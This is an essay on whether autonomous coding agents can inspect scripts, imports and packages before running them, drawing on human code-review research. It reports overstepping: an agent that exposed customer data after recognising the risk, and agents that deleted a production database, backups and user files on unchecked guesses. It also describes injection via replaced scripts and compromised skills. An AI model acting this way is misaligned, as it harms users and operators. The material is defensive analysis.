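# Should autonomous coding agents inspect before they execute, and how well can they?

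## What does it mean for a coding agent to inspect before it executes?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read files, write files and run shell commands (typed instructions that start programs). Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. A developer describes an outcome, such as getting a failing test to pass, and the agent searches the project, edits files and runs programs until the work is done, often over dozens of steps that nobody watches individually. Other people wrote many of these programs, such as a colleague's helper script, a package from a public registry or a build file that came with a downloaded project. Often neither the user nor the agent has read them.

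Inspection means examining code or the state of a system before an action to decide whether to take it. It seems clearly worthwhile, since an unread program can do anything that the account running it can do. It is harder to tell how much inspection achieves, because it involves several steps in sequence and any of them can fail.

### The loop, and whose permissions it uses

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of Codex. The user's request goes into a prompt. The model answers with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list a folder's contents. The harness, the program around the model, carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes its final message to the user.

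UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of teaching slides, traces a command through three layers of software. The model generates the command `pytest -q`, which runs a project's tests. The harness checks the command against its policy. The operating system then runs it as a process with ordinary permissions, and a line of output ("2 failed, 14 passed") goes back to the model. The harness can therefore stop any command before it runs. After it runs, the model's information about it comes mostly from the printed output, which may show very little of what the process did.

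"Ordinary permissions" usually means the user's own. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that the agent can use any command the user could run. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, writes that Codex runs with a real user's permissions by default, which is why OpenAI restricts its commands. Programs that the agent starts inherit the same permissions. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) examines a set-up in which the agent and the build share one user account, and the compiler is a child process of the agent's shell. A script that an agent launches on an unprotected laptop can therefore read the saved passwords and cloud keys that the laptop's owner can read.

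Some of the inputs that steer the agent should have less power over it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) treats the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted, and everything from the project folder or command output as untrusted. The model reads both as text in one transcript. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), agents cannot reliably tell a developer's instructions from malicious ones hidden in untrusted content, so an outsider who can write a file that the agent reads may be able to act with the developer's permissions.

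### How code comes to run

In the simplest case, an agent runs a script because the user asks it to run `prepare_data.py`, for example, or because a file in the workspace (the folder in which the agent works) recommends it. Yang, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Harm*, built test cases in which an attacker had replaced a helper script that the user's request referred to. A script can also come from a "skill", a folder of written instructions and optional scripts that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, note that the instructions can direct the agent to a bundled script that downloads and executes more code from the network.

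Importing a Python module is a less visible way to execute code, because it can seem like just looking something up. A program imports a module to use a function from another file, but the module can contain executable statements as well as definitions. According to the Python documentation, those statements run the first time a program imports the module. A script with no harmful code of its own can therefore run harmful code just by importing a module that contains it.

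Installing a package can run code before any program uses the package. In npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, packages could long declare scripts that ran automatically during installation. Since version 12, released in July 2026, scripts from dependencies (outside code that a program loads) run only if the project explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The change also covers native builds, which npm used to start for any package containing a file called `binding.gyp`, even if the package declared no install script (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026). Someone who read only the package's script list would have missed these builds. The new default applies only during installation, so code inside the package still runs when a program imports it.

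A compiled file has been translated from source code into a form for machines. Yang and colleagues planted their scripts as Python source, PYC files (Python's compiled format) or ELF binaries (the usual format for Linux programs). The agent can run any of the three with one command, but it can open and read only the source as text.

Finally, a setting can launch a program when somebody opens a project or starts the agent. Claude Code, for instance, supports hooks, which are programs the user attaches to the agent's loop, and can connect to external tool servers. Anthropic warns that a session with write access to the relevant configuration files can leave behind hooks or servers that run outside the sandbox at the next launch. These can run even if no command in the later session mentions them.

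These routes combine. A two-word test command loads the test files, which import the project's own modules, which import packages, some of which load compiled libraries. Inspection depth is how far an agent follows that chain. The agent may stop at the command, the script, its local imports, its dependencies, or the compiled files. The word "inspected" covers both an agent that has opened only the script and one that has followed every import.

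### Four steps and a product

For inspection to prevent harm, four things have to happen.

1. The agent, or whatever checks on its behalf, finds what will run.
2. It reads the part that matters.
3. It recognises what is wrong there.
4. It holds the command back.

Finding fails when the agent stops too early in the chain or judges a file by its name. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) lists scripts, build files and binaries among the things that may do more than their names or the command text suggest. Reading fails when a file is compiled, or when the agent opens only the first hundred lines and the payload (the part that does something the user did not ask for) is on line 400. Recognition is the step closest to what human code reviewers do, and it can fail even when the agent has read the harmful line. Holding back requires a gate, a point where the command waits for a check that can stop it. That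 check can be the agent's own decision, a classifier, a fixed rule or a person's answer to a permission prompt.

In a simple model, the chance that inspection prevents the harm is the product of the chances at each step:

$$P(\text{prevented}) = P(\text{found}) \times P(\text{read} \mid \text{found}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{held} \mid \text{recognised})$$

The vertical bar means "given that": each factor counts only the cases that got through the step before.

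Take some invented numbers. Suppose an agent finds the harmful file 90% of the time, reads the relevant part in 90% of those cases, recognises the problem in half of the cases where it has read it, and holds back in 60% of the cases where it has recognised it. Then

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.243$$

or about 0.24. No single step looks disastrous, and yet inspection lets through about three harmful programs in four. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so effort spent on the strong steps is mostly wasted. An agent that found the right file every time would raise the total only to 0.27. Perfect recognition would double it, to about 0.49, and perfect restraint would bring it to about 0.41.

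Multiplying the factors works only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, which matters to anyone filling them in from published measurements. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all harmful programs are easy both to read and to recognise, while the agent fails at both steps on the other half. Each step succeeds on 50% of all the programs, so multiplying the two rates gives 25%. But the agent gets through both steps on 50% of them, because the successes fall on the same programs. Multiplying rates from separate experiments on different sets of code can likewise give a result that is too low or too high.

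The steps are worth separating because researchers have observed agents completing one and failing at the next. Yang and colleagues record whether an agent read the injected text separately from whether the attack worked, because an agent that never opened the bad file has not resisted anything. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, reports a case in which an agent recognised a risk and went ahead anyway. The risk lay in the request itself, not in a hidden script. A user asked the model Kimi-K3, running in the Codex harness, to let anyone download internal support files without logging in. In its reasoning, the model recognised that this would expose customers' data and weighed whether to pause. It then cited the harness's instruction to work autonomously, made the change and published it. In another run, the same model in the same harness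 also recognised the risk, but it stopped because it read the same instruction as no licence to bypass safety judgement.

The product doesn't account for false alarms or for harm that something else prevents. An agent that refuses every script scores a perfect 1 but is useless. A sandbox, which limits what a running program can reach, can stop a script from sending passwords to a stranger even when neither the agent nor the user suspects anything. If inspection prevents 24% of harms and a sandbox would independently block 80% of them (also an invented figure), the two together prevent $1 - 0.757 \times 0.2$, or about 85%, mostly because of the sandbox. The new npm default can also prevent harm without recognizing it, because it blocks install scripts whether or not anything is wrong with them.

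### Hostile code and mistaken beliefs

So far the danger has been malicious code, which is common. Li and colleagues describe a campaign in February 2026 that compromised at least 1,184 skills in one community marketplace to steal credentials, and another that passed 1.7 million installations in July 2026 and collected login keys and cloud credentials from developers' machines.

A command that does what it appears to do can cause just as much damage if the agent has a false belief about the system. In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, deleted the company's production database and all its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy used for testing. According to Computing's *AI coding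 agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, when later asked why, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and added, "I didn't verify." A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what went on inside it, but this one fits what happened. There are other such cases. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that mishandled folders that were links to other folders.

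Milder mistakes of this kind are common. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of how coding agents go wrong, traces 30.7% of their decisive errors to a false premise about the task or the environment, more than to any other single cause. This suggests that agents often fail because of unchecked assumptions, but it doesn't measure how often they do damage, since these errors spoiled tasks without necessarily destroying anything.

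Reading source code would not have helped PocketOS, since the deletion command worked as designed. The four steps still apply, but to the state of the system: the agent finds out what the command will touch, looks at it, notices that it is not what the plan assumed, and stops. These checks often take one short command each, such as printing the current folder, listing the files that a pattern matches, or looking up which environment a storage volume belongs to. They are hard because nothing prompts the agent to make them. It has no strange-looking script to make it suspicious, and it mistakes its false belief for knowledge.

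The belief can also be about what the user wants. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) gives "prepare the directory for a clean run" as an example of a benign request that an unsafe agent could interpret too broadly. The example involves no attacker and no mistaken belief about the disk. The agent would have to check the scope of its instructions, which may require asking the user.

### Testing, containment and review afterwards

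Running a program to see what it does is testing. It can reveal behaviour that reading would miss, but by then the program has run. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that had to rename files using a preinstalled skill containing a compiled program. The agent noticed suspicious behaviour, tried the program on copied files in a directory it called a "sandbox", rejected it and renamed the files itself. Ten junk files still appeared in the real workspace, because copying the inputs changed which files the program worked on but didn't limit where it could write. In a run with another model, the agent used `chroot`, which gives a process a different top-level folder, and the observed writes stayed inside that folder.

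Testing also tends to show only whether a package works, and a package that passes every functional test can still be unsafe. In another of their tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 restored an old version of a dependency and confirmed that it worked, but never checked whether that version met the project's security requirements.

Containment limits what a program can reach but doesn't determine whether it should run. In Codex, OpenAI separates the sandbox, which sets technical boundaries, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing them. Wiesen adds that the sandbox's limits apply to every process a command starts, however many imports deep the harmful code lies. This is an advantage over reading the code, which requires following each import in turn. But Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, while file tools, hooks and outside tool servers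 run directly on the user's machine unless the user isolates the whole agent. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that a sandbox may protect the host computer without preventing the agent from misusing a remote service for which it has valid credentials.

Review after the fact depends on being able to undo changes. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic says this does not cover databases, deployments and other remote systems, which is where the PocketOS deletion took place. *Shall We Approve?* proposes a middle option between review before and after execution, in which every shell command needs approval before its effects become final and a snapshot can be restored if approval is denied. This relies on the container to keep the effects inside, because restoring a snapshot cannot retrieve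 a password that has already left the machine.

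## How many defects do human code reviewers find?

Programmers have checked one another's code by reading it for at least fifty years, so human review is a natural guide to what inspection can achieve. The most important figure is the detection rate, or recall, which is the share of the faults present that a reviewer finds. It measures two of the four steps together, reading and recognising, because someone has already given the reviewer the right file. In one early case, the reported rate was 82%. The rate for a single reading of a piece of code is probably lower, and there is little reason to expect 82% from the quick reviews that most software gets today.

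### Formal inspection at IBM

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described inspecting a program twice, first when the detailed design was complete and again when the code had compiled cleanly but had not been tested. A full inspection had five stages. It began with an overview for the whole team, usually four people, though a code inspection could skip this. The members then prepared alone, studying the material and lists of the errors that recent inspections had found most often. At the inspection meeting, a reader paraphrased the program piece by piece while the others looked for errors. A moderator, preferably from another project, recorded each error, and the team did not stop to work out solutions. The author then fixed the errors (rework), and the moderator made sure every one had been dealt with (follow-up).

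Fagan defined the success of an inspection as

$$\text{detection efficiency} = \frac{\text{errors found by the inspection}}{\text{total errors in the product before the inspection}} \times 100$$

The top number is easy to count. The bottom one isn't, because nobody knows how many errors a program contains.

The 82% comes from one COBOL program of 4,439 statements, which two programmers wrote at the insurer Aetna in 1975. The design and code inspections together found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing found another eight, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none. Fagan took the total to be 46, and 38 out of 46 is about 82%. The figure combines both inspections and assumes that no errors remained undetected after six months of use. If, hypothetically, another ten errors per thousand statements had remained, the rate would have been 38 out of 56, or 68%.

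In a second case, from systems programming, the two inspections together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development, a total that excludes errors customers found later. Fagan points out that each inspection alone must have found less than the two together, but he gives no separate rates. If both inspections were equally good and either could have found any error, each would have found about 42% of the errors still present when it took place in the systems case, and about 58% in the Aetna case. This estimate is crude because a design inspection can't find mistakes made later, during coding.

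One of Fagan's comparisons doesn't require knowing the total number of defects. A sample of inspected code showed 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in later testing than a sample reviewed in a "walk-through", a looser group discussion led by the code's author. This is decent evidence that the formal procedure beat the informal one at IBM. But the comparison covers only one sample of each, Fagan was promoting the method, and he warns that his results cannot represent every situation.

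### What extra reviewers added

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) tested whether adding reviewers raises the detection rate. The experiment ran for 18 months on a live project at Lucent Technologies, where a team was writing a compiler for the developers of a telephone switching system. The researchers randomly assigned 88 inspections to teams of one, two or four reviewers, drawn mainly from a pool of 11 professional developers. Each unit of code, about 300 lines long, went to either one team or two. In some of the two-team inspections, the code's author had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team started.

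Teams of two or four reviewers found more defects than lone reviewers, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. Two people reviewing separately found about as many defects as two reviewing together. Repairing the code between review sessions did not reliably help, and with two-person teams it roughly doubled the waiting time.

The result for teams of four is odd, because reviewers in this project rarely found the same defects. In the typical inspection, no two reviewers noted the same defect while preparing. Four people who prepare equally well and don't duplicate each other's work should find more defects than two people would. Porter and colleagues suspect that meetings were the cause, because larger teams dismissed a larger share of the issues their members had raised, and some of those may have been real defects. Only 13 of the inspections used teams of four, so the study could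 also have missed a modest benefit.

Of the issues recorded at review meetings, 18% were true defects, meaning that the author had to change the code to meet its requirements or design or to make it more efficient. Another 60% led only to changes in readability or coding style, and 22% led to no change. In individual reviewers' notes, true defects made up 13% of the entries. The 22% is a share of the issues raised, not of the harmless code reviewed, so it isn't a false alarm rate. Porter and colleagues attribute many of the style issues to disagreements between reviewers about conventions, and suggest leaving such matters to automated tools or standards.

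### The unknown total

Porter and colleagues could compare teams, but they could not say what share of the defects any team had found without knowing the total number in each unit. They considered three ways of estimating that total.

The simplest way to compare reviewers' effectiveness is to assume that all code is equally faulty and compare defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines. This can mislead, because a low density can result from either poor reviewing or good code. In Porter and colleagues' data from a compiler project, the median fell from 18 defects per thousand lines in the first phase to 10 in the second. The reviewers may have become less effective, but Porter and colleagues suggest reasons the code itself may have improved. Once the first part of the compiler was running, developers could test their new code more thoroughly before inspection, and they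 were also getting used to the programming language.

Another approach, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. If one reviewer finds $n_1$ defects, another independently finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same, then the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one reviewer finds six defects and the other finds four, with two in common. The estimated total is 12, and they have found eight different defects, so about four remain. The method relies on overlap, but the Lucent reviewers found almost no defects in common. The formula gives no estimate when $m = 0$, and Porter and colleagues abandoned the method.

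The lack of overlap could mean that a great many defects remained, or that reviewers each noticed different kinds of fault. Chance may also have played a part, because at a median of 12 defects per thousand lines, a 300-line unit yielded only three or four defects for the reviewers to share. Whatever the explanation, one reviewer regularly missed what a colleague found, so a clean report from a single reviewer was weak evidence that the code had no defects.

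The most accurate way to measure what reviewers miss is to follow the code through testing and into use and count the defects that turn up, as Fagan did. This takes years and still misses defects that nobody runs into. Someone must also decide whether each later change fixed an old defect or met a new customer request.

Much larger datasets have the same gap. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) covers 267,046 review requests from ten open source projects and identifies 413 changes that contained a vulnerability, or about one in 650. That ratio is neither the share of changes that were vulnerable nor the share of vulnerabilities that reviewers caught, because both would require a count of the vulnerable changes that nobody noticed.

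### Light review and the defects that remain

Few large projects now review code the way Fagan's teams did. In Gerrit, a widely used review tool, an author uploads a proposed change, reviewers leave comments and a score, and the tool merges the change once it meets the project's criteria. The process requires no meeting or checklist. Reviews also serve purposes other than finding defects. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of review at Microsoft by Bacchelli and Bird, which found that improving a change was a main motive but that sharing knowledge within the team was also very important. Microsoft developers complained that reviews often dwelt on minor logic errors instead of deeper design problems.

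McIntosh and colleagues studied whether this lighter kind of review reduces the number of defects that reach users. For two releases of Qt (a framework for building applications) and one each of VTK and ITK (toolkits for graphics and image analysis), they counted the defects that developers fixed in each component in the six months after release. They then modelled that count using the share of changes that had been reviewed, along with the component's size, earlier defects, number of occasional contributors and other known predictors.

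Components with more of their changes reviewed tended to have fewer later defects, but the link was statistically significant in only two of the four releases, Qt 5.0 and VTK. The model predicts at least one later defect in a typical Qt 5.0 component if less than 60% of its changes were reviewed. This result is weaker than it sounds because McIntosh and colleagues rounded every positive prediction up to a whole number, so a predicted 0.1 defects counts as one.

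Their raw counts allow a simpler comparison, between components with every change reviewed and all the others.

| Release | Fully reviewed components with a later defect | Other components with a later defect |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

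Fully reviewed components were less likely than others to be defective in Qt and more likely to be in ITK, while VTK had too few of them to compare. McIntosh and colleagues found that fully reviewed components had significantly fewer defects only in Qt 5.1, one of the releases where review coverage had not mattered in the model. Many defects still got through in components where reviewers had approved every change. The counts don't account for each component's size or activity, so they don't show that review made ITK worse.

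The amount of discussion seemed to matter more. In all three releases that McIntosh and colleagues could test, fully reviewed components had more later defects when more of their changes were approved without comment from another person. This is what one would expect if approval without comment often means that nobody read the change closely.

Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) weakened both findings in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, which reanalysed the Qt data with McIntosh's help and added six releases of Google's Chrome browser. For Qt 5.0, their model explained 62% of the variation in later defects with review measures and 61% without them. The review measures that appeared to matter changed from release to release, and also depended on which of several closely correlated variables the analyst kept. In a second kind of model, which maps how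 all the variables depend on one another, only earlier defects, component size and the number of occasional contributors were directly linked to later defects across the combined data. McIntosh told Krutauz and colleagues that he did not expect review measures to explain more than the traditional measures do.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because developers give risky code more attention. In Chrome 39, the components with the most reviews had a 70% chance of a later defect, against 18% for those with the fewest. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* reports a similar pattern in Chromium, the open source project behind Chrome, where files reviewed by more developers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. Important and frequently changed files probably get more reviewers and also have more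 faults.

I would be equally wrong to read the work of Krutauz and colleagues as evidence that review finds nothing.

Chrome's developers must review every change, and about 90% of the components in Qt 5.0 were fully reviewed, so neither project offers much unreviewed code for comparison. The models compare components that got more review with components that got less, and even the less-reviewed ones may already have most of the benefit. The models also provide little evidence about the detection rate, because if reviewers caught half the defects in every component, the comparison would show no effect of review.

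### Reviewers looking for security faults

Researchers can measure how many defects reviewers miss, without knowing the total number in ordinary code, by giving them code with known faults. In one experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, such as places where an attacker's text could reach the database as a command. None of them found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that part of the difference between reviewers was how readily they flagged something rather than how well they could tell good code from bad.

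Finding security faults can be harder than ordinary review because the faults often do no harm until somebody sends an input the programmer didn't anticipate. A reviewer who checks only that the program does its job will miss them. But these developers knew they were looking for vulnerabilities and the application was small, which made the task easier.

Knowing what to look for helps reviewers, within limits. In an online experiment with 146 participants, most of them software developers, reviewers spotted a missing check on user input much more easily when the code made a familiar attack visible. Some who had missed the flaw found it on a second look after a prompt about it, but many still could not when the familiar attack was absent. Recognition seems to depend heavily on whether the flaw resembles one the reviewer has seen before.

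### A range to carry forward

A reasonable guess is that one formal inspection by a prepared team finds about half of the ordinary faults, with a rough range of 40% to 60%. This estimate is calculated from Fagan's two cases, and any errors that were never discovered would lower it. Around 80% is better treated as an upper limit, since one small project reached it with two inspections and a generous way of counting. Light review probably finds a smaller share because it skips the preparation and the meeting, but the field studies give no rate for it. A large study of reviews at Cisco suggests that the rate also depends on how much code is reviewed, how fast, and how tired the reviewers are. For security faults, results vary so much between reviewers and between kinds of fault that a single average would not be very useful.

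Almost none of these reviewers was looking for deliberately hidden code. Fagan's checklists covered mistakes such as testing the wrong condition or passing the wrong parameters. The reader at his meetings was usually the programmer who had written or would write the code, and in Gerrit the author answers reviewers' questions. These methods rely on an author who wants the review to succeed. An attacker can write the code in a form that reviewers tend to miss, explain it misleadingly, or put the payload in a file that nobody opens. Any of these would make the detection rate lower than it is for honest mistakes.

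Some malicious code should be easier to catch, though. A script meant to prepare a data table has no good reason to read saved passwords and send them to an unknown server, and a reviewer can see that without following difficult logic. So reviewers could catch hidden malicious code more or less often than ordinary faults, depending on how carefully the attacker has disguised it.

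## How do review size, reading speed and fatigue change what reviewers find?

Code reviewers are often advised to look at no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, read no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stop after 60 to 90 minutes. All three limits appear in a 2006 study of programmers at Cisco, which later advice still cites. If the limits hold for reading in general, they should also apply to a coding agent that reads a script before running it, but they may not if they result from human fatigue.

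### The Cisco study

Smart Bear Software, which published the study, sells code review tools, and the Cisco team used one of them. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, Smart Bear's own summary, describes how 50 developers of a conferencing product reviewed every change before it entered the shared codebase. Over ten months, they completed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Reviewers saw the old and new code side by side and commented on individual lines. The author could not check in a change until every reviewer agreed that no defects remained. The tool recorded the number of lines, the time spent and the defects logged.

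The defect logs proved unreliable, so Smart Bear picked 300 reviews at random and counted the defects by reading the discussions. It counted any code change that would not have happened without the review as a defect, so the total could include matters of style. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a sceptical commentary that quotes the study at length, reports an average of 32 defects per thousand lines, though 61% of the reviews found none. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average. Of the reviews done at more than 450 lines an hour, 87% found fewer defects per line than average.

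The size limit comes from a chart on which defect density dropped steeply above 200 lines, and the speed limit from a similar chart of density against lines read per hour. The time limit has a weaker basis. Smart Bear's summary calculates it from the other two limits, because 400 lines at 400 lines an hour take one hour. The summary adds that many other studies agree with this limit, and treats the match as a sign that the whole study is credible. But the calculation is not evidence that reviewers get worse after an hour. The full study claims that detection rates "plummet" after 60 to 90 minutes, but this is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the number of defects found per hour is constant "regardless of external factors".

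### What defect density leaves out

Both charts show defect density, which counts only the defects found, as Smart Bear's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* acknowledges. It can be rewritten as a ratio of two speeds:

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{defects found}}{\text{lines read}} = \frac{\text{defects found per hour}}{\text{lines read per hour}}$$

Smart Bear tells teams to expect about 15 defects an hour. Suppose a reviewer finds exactly 15 every hour, and spends one hour on a 100-line change and another on a 1,000-line change. The defect densities are 150 and 15 per thousand lines, a tenfold drop, even though the reviewer found defects at the same rate in both. If the reviewer had spent ten hours on the longer change at that rate, they would have found 150 defects, and the two densities would be equal.

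The reviewer may well have missed more in the long change. If both changes contained 200 faults per thousand lines (an invented and very high figure), the reviewer found 15 of 20 faults (75%) in the short one and 15 of 200 (7.5%) in the long one. The rate fell because the reviewer spent less time on each line, so more time would help as much as a smaller change. But the long change might consist mostly of renamed variables and contain only 16 faults. The reviewer would still have found 15 faults per thousand lines, but the detection rate would be 94%.

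The speed limit has the same problem. If a reviewer finds a steady 15 defects an hour, defect density falls to the study's average of 32 per thousand lines at about 470 lines an hour, close to the 450 at which Cisco's reviewers usually fell below average. A reviewer who always found defects at the same hourly rate would therefore appear to become ineffective near Smart Bear's limit.

Cisco's reviewers did not find defects at such a steady rate. Smart Bear infers a constant rate because 94% of reviews found fewer than 20 defects an hour whatever their size, but most reviews found none, so the figure shows an upper limit more than a constant rate. Reviewers also showed no clear tendency to read longer changes faster. If that is right, the arithmetic explains less of the drop in defect density as changes get larger, because the reviewer in the example reads the long change ten times as fast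 as the short one. Chance could explain some of the rest. One defect in a ten-line change gives a density of 100 per thousand lines, so the highest densities will tend to come from small reviews even if reviewers find the same share of faults in changes of every size.

*Creating Optimal Reviews* (2011), from Atlassian, which also sells review tools, reports that time per file fell steeply over the first ten files and kept falling after that. In the largest reviews, people passed hundreds of lines a second, too fast to read. It seems safe to conclude that reviewers miss defects when they rush, and that they rush very large reviews. The evidence for a cutoff at 200 or 400 lines is much weaker.

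Smart Bear claims that reviewers who stay within the limits will find 70% to 90% of the defects present, but it gives no data for this. Its summary quotes a rule of thumb that new code has at least 50 defects per thousand lines. At 50 per thousand, 400 lines would contain 20 defects, and an hour's reading would find 15 of them, or 75%, which is within the claimed range. But this calculation assumes the number of defects present instead of measuring it. Smart Bear also concluded that light review finds as many defects as formal inspection in a fifth of the time, although no team at Cisco formally inspected the same code for comparison.

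One of the study's side results matters more for untrusted code. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added notes explaining the change to the reviewer. Defect density in these reviews was most often zero and never exceeded 30. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had made reviewers less careful. Smart Bear read a sample and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes or raised questions about other lines. The commentary's author leaned towards the second, and wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the lines that the notes covered. Both effects could be real. An attacker who writes a helpful explanation of a malicious script has no mistakes to correct, but would benefit if the explanation made reviewers less careful.

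Large changes have become a more pressing concern since developers began using AI to write code. *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* reports that one team's average change grew from 232 to 817 lines and its median from 66 to 210, and it cites the Cisco limit as a reason to worry. The concern is reasonable even without that limit, because the team's reviewers are giving each line less time than before unless they now spend about three times as long on each change.

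### Larger datasets from GitHub

On GitHub, developers submit changes as pull requests, which others review before merging them. *Modern Code Review*, an online textbook chapter, reports that 66% to 75% of all defects are detected in changes of 200 to 400 lines, and attributes this figure to a study of 212,687 pull requests from 82 open source projects. The paper it cites is Mariotto, Adriano, Eichhorn and colleagues (2025), *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale*. According to its abstract, the researchers used automatic classification to score the quality of the pull requests against six software engineering competencies, and tested whether language models could improve the written descriptions. The abstract gives no defect figures by change size, so the 66% to 75% figure should not be relied on without a better source.

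Even a correct figure of this kind would not be a detection rate. It would give the share of the detected defects that came from mid-sized changes, which depends heavily on how much code, and how many defects, those changes contain. In this invented example, reviewers find 500 of 1,000 defects:

| Size of change | Defects present | Defects found | Share of all found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
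| Under 200 lines | 150 | 120 | 24% | 80% |
| 200 to 400 lines | 800 | 350 | 70% | 44% |
| Over 400 lines | 50 | 30 | 6% | 60% |

Reviewers do worst on mid-sized changes, even though these account for 70% of the defects found, so that share doesn't measure how well reviewers find defects. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects on similar grounds to a Microsoft paper's use of the finding that only about 15% of review comments point to a possible defect, since reviewers who comment on many other things may still find most of the defects.

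Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, measured something closer to missed defects. They collected 330,343 pull requests that changed at least two files, from 182 projects. They labelled a file as having a "latent bug" if the next pull request to touch it included a bug-fixing commit that changed it. By this measure, more than 60% of files had latent bugs in pull requests of two or three files, 35% in those of exactly ten, and more than 59% in those of over twenty. They suggest that the rate may be high in the smallest pull requests because reviewers have too little context.

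The label is too rough to support strong conclusions. It marks 57% of files as buggy, and it relies on words such as "fix" and "error" in commit messages. The later fix might concern a fault that was in the file before the reviewed change, or one unrelated to that change. The overall association with size was also weak. These data don't support the idea that smaller reviews are always safer, and they don't establish ten files as a good size.

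The same study found that each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that any given file received a comment (the chance that it did divided by the chance that it didn't) by about 9%. Over ten additional files, this compounds to a reduction of about 60%. Some of this is again arithmetic, because a reviewer who writes three comments on every pull request can comment on at most three files, whether there are five or twenty. The reviewer may also have read a file carefully and found no problems to comment on.

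### Do reviewers get tired?

Experiments by Alastair Dunsmore and colleagues at the University of Strathclyde provide better evidence for the one-hour limit. O'Reilly's chapter *A Developer Does a Little Code Review*, which plots data from 2000, reports that reviewers found about one defect every ten minutes at first. At around 60 minutes their pace dropped suddenly, and they no longer reliably found another defect with ten more minutes of review.

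Reviewers' slowing pace of finding defects is often attributed to fatigue, and that may be right. *Practical Code Inspection for Object-Oriented Systems*, by Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, describes experiments in which third-year computer science students, new to code inspection, each read code at about 100 lines an hour for one and a half to two hours. Because the amount of code was fixed, the pace would also drop if the students had finished their first reading, or if they had found the easy defects and only hard ones remained. A steady rise in the number of defects found, followed by a sudden stop, is roughly what one would expect from somebody who reads a program once from top to bottom and then rereads it. Giving the students a new program after an hour would help to separate these explanations, because tired students would find few defects in that program too.

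Later sources also overstate the result. *Modern Code Review* says defect discovery falls to "near zero" after an hour. Entropic Thoughts applies the limit to the first hour of reviewing in a day, and suggests that code beyond about 300 lines per developer per day might be left unreviewed. An experiment with one session per sitting can't support a daily limit, because people rest between sessions.

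Researchers have also looked for fatigue in working projects. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied Chromium OS, the open source version of Google's laptop operating system. Their case-control study took 516 reviews in which a reviewer caught a security defect and 374 that had approved a change containing one, then looked back for differences between the two groups. The researchers found the groups through separate searches, one of review comments and the other of the project's bug tracker, so the 58% of these reviews that caught a defect is not a detection rate.

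Reviewers who had taken part in more reviews were less likely to have caught the defect. The odds fell by about 1% with each past review, so the difference is large for people with hundreds of them. Paul and colleagues offer three possible reasons: busy reviewers become less careful, they have less time for each review, or spotting security faults takes skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. Only the first is fatigue, and the study can't show whether a reviewer was tired at the time because it counted reviews over a person's whole history on the project, not in the preceding day or week.

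Longer reviews caught more security defects, but review time ran from the start of the review until the change was merged or abandoned, and a change could sit untouched for most of that period. Catching a defect may also have made the review longer, since the reviewer usually has to wait for the author to fix it. The finding is therefore poor evidence for the advice to read slowly.

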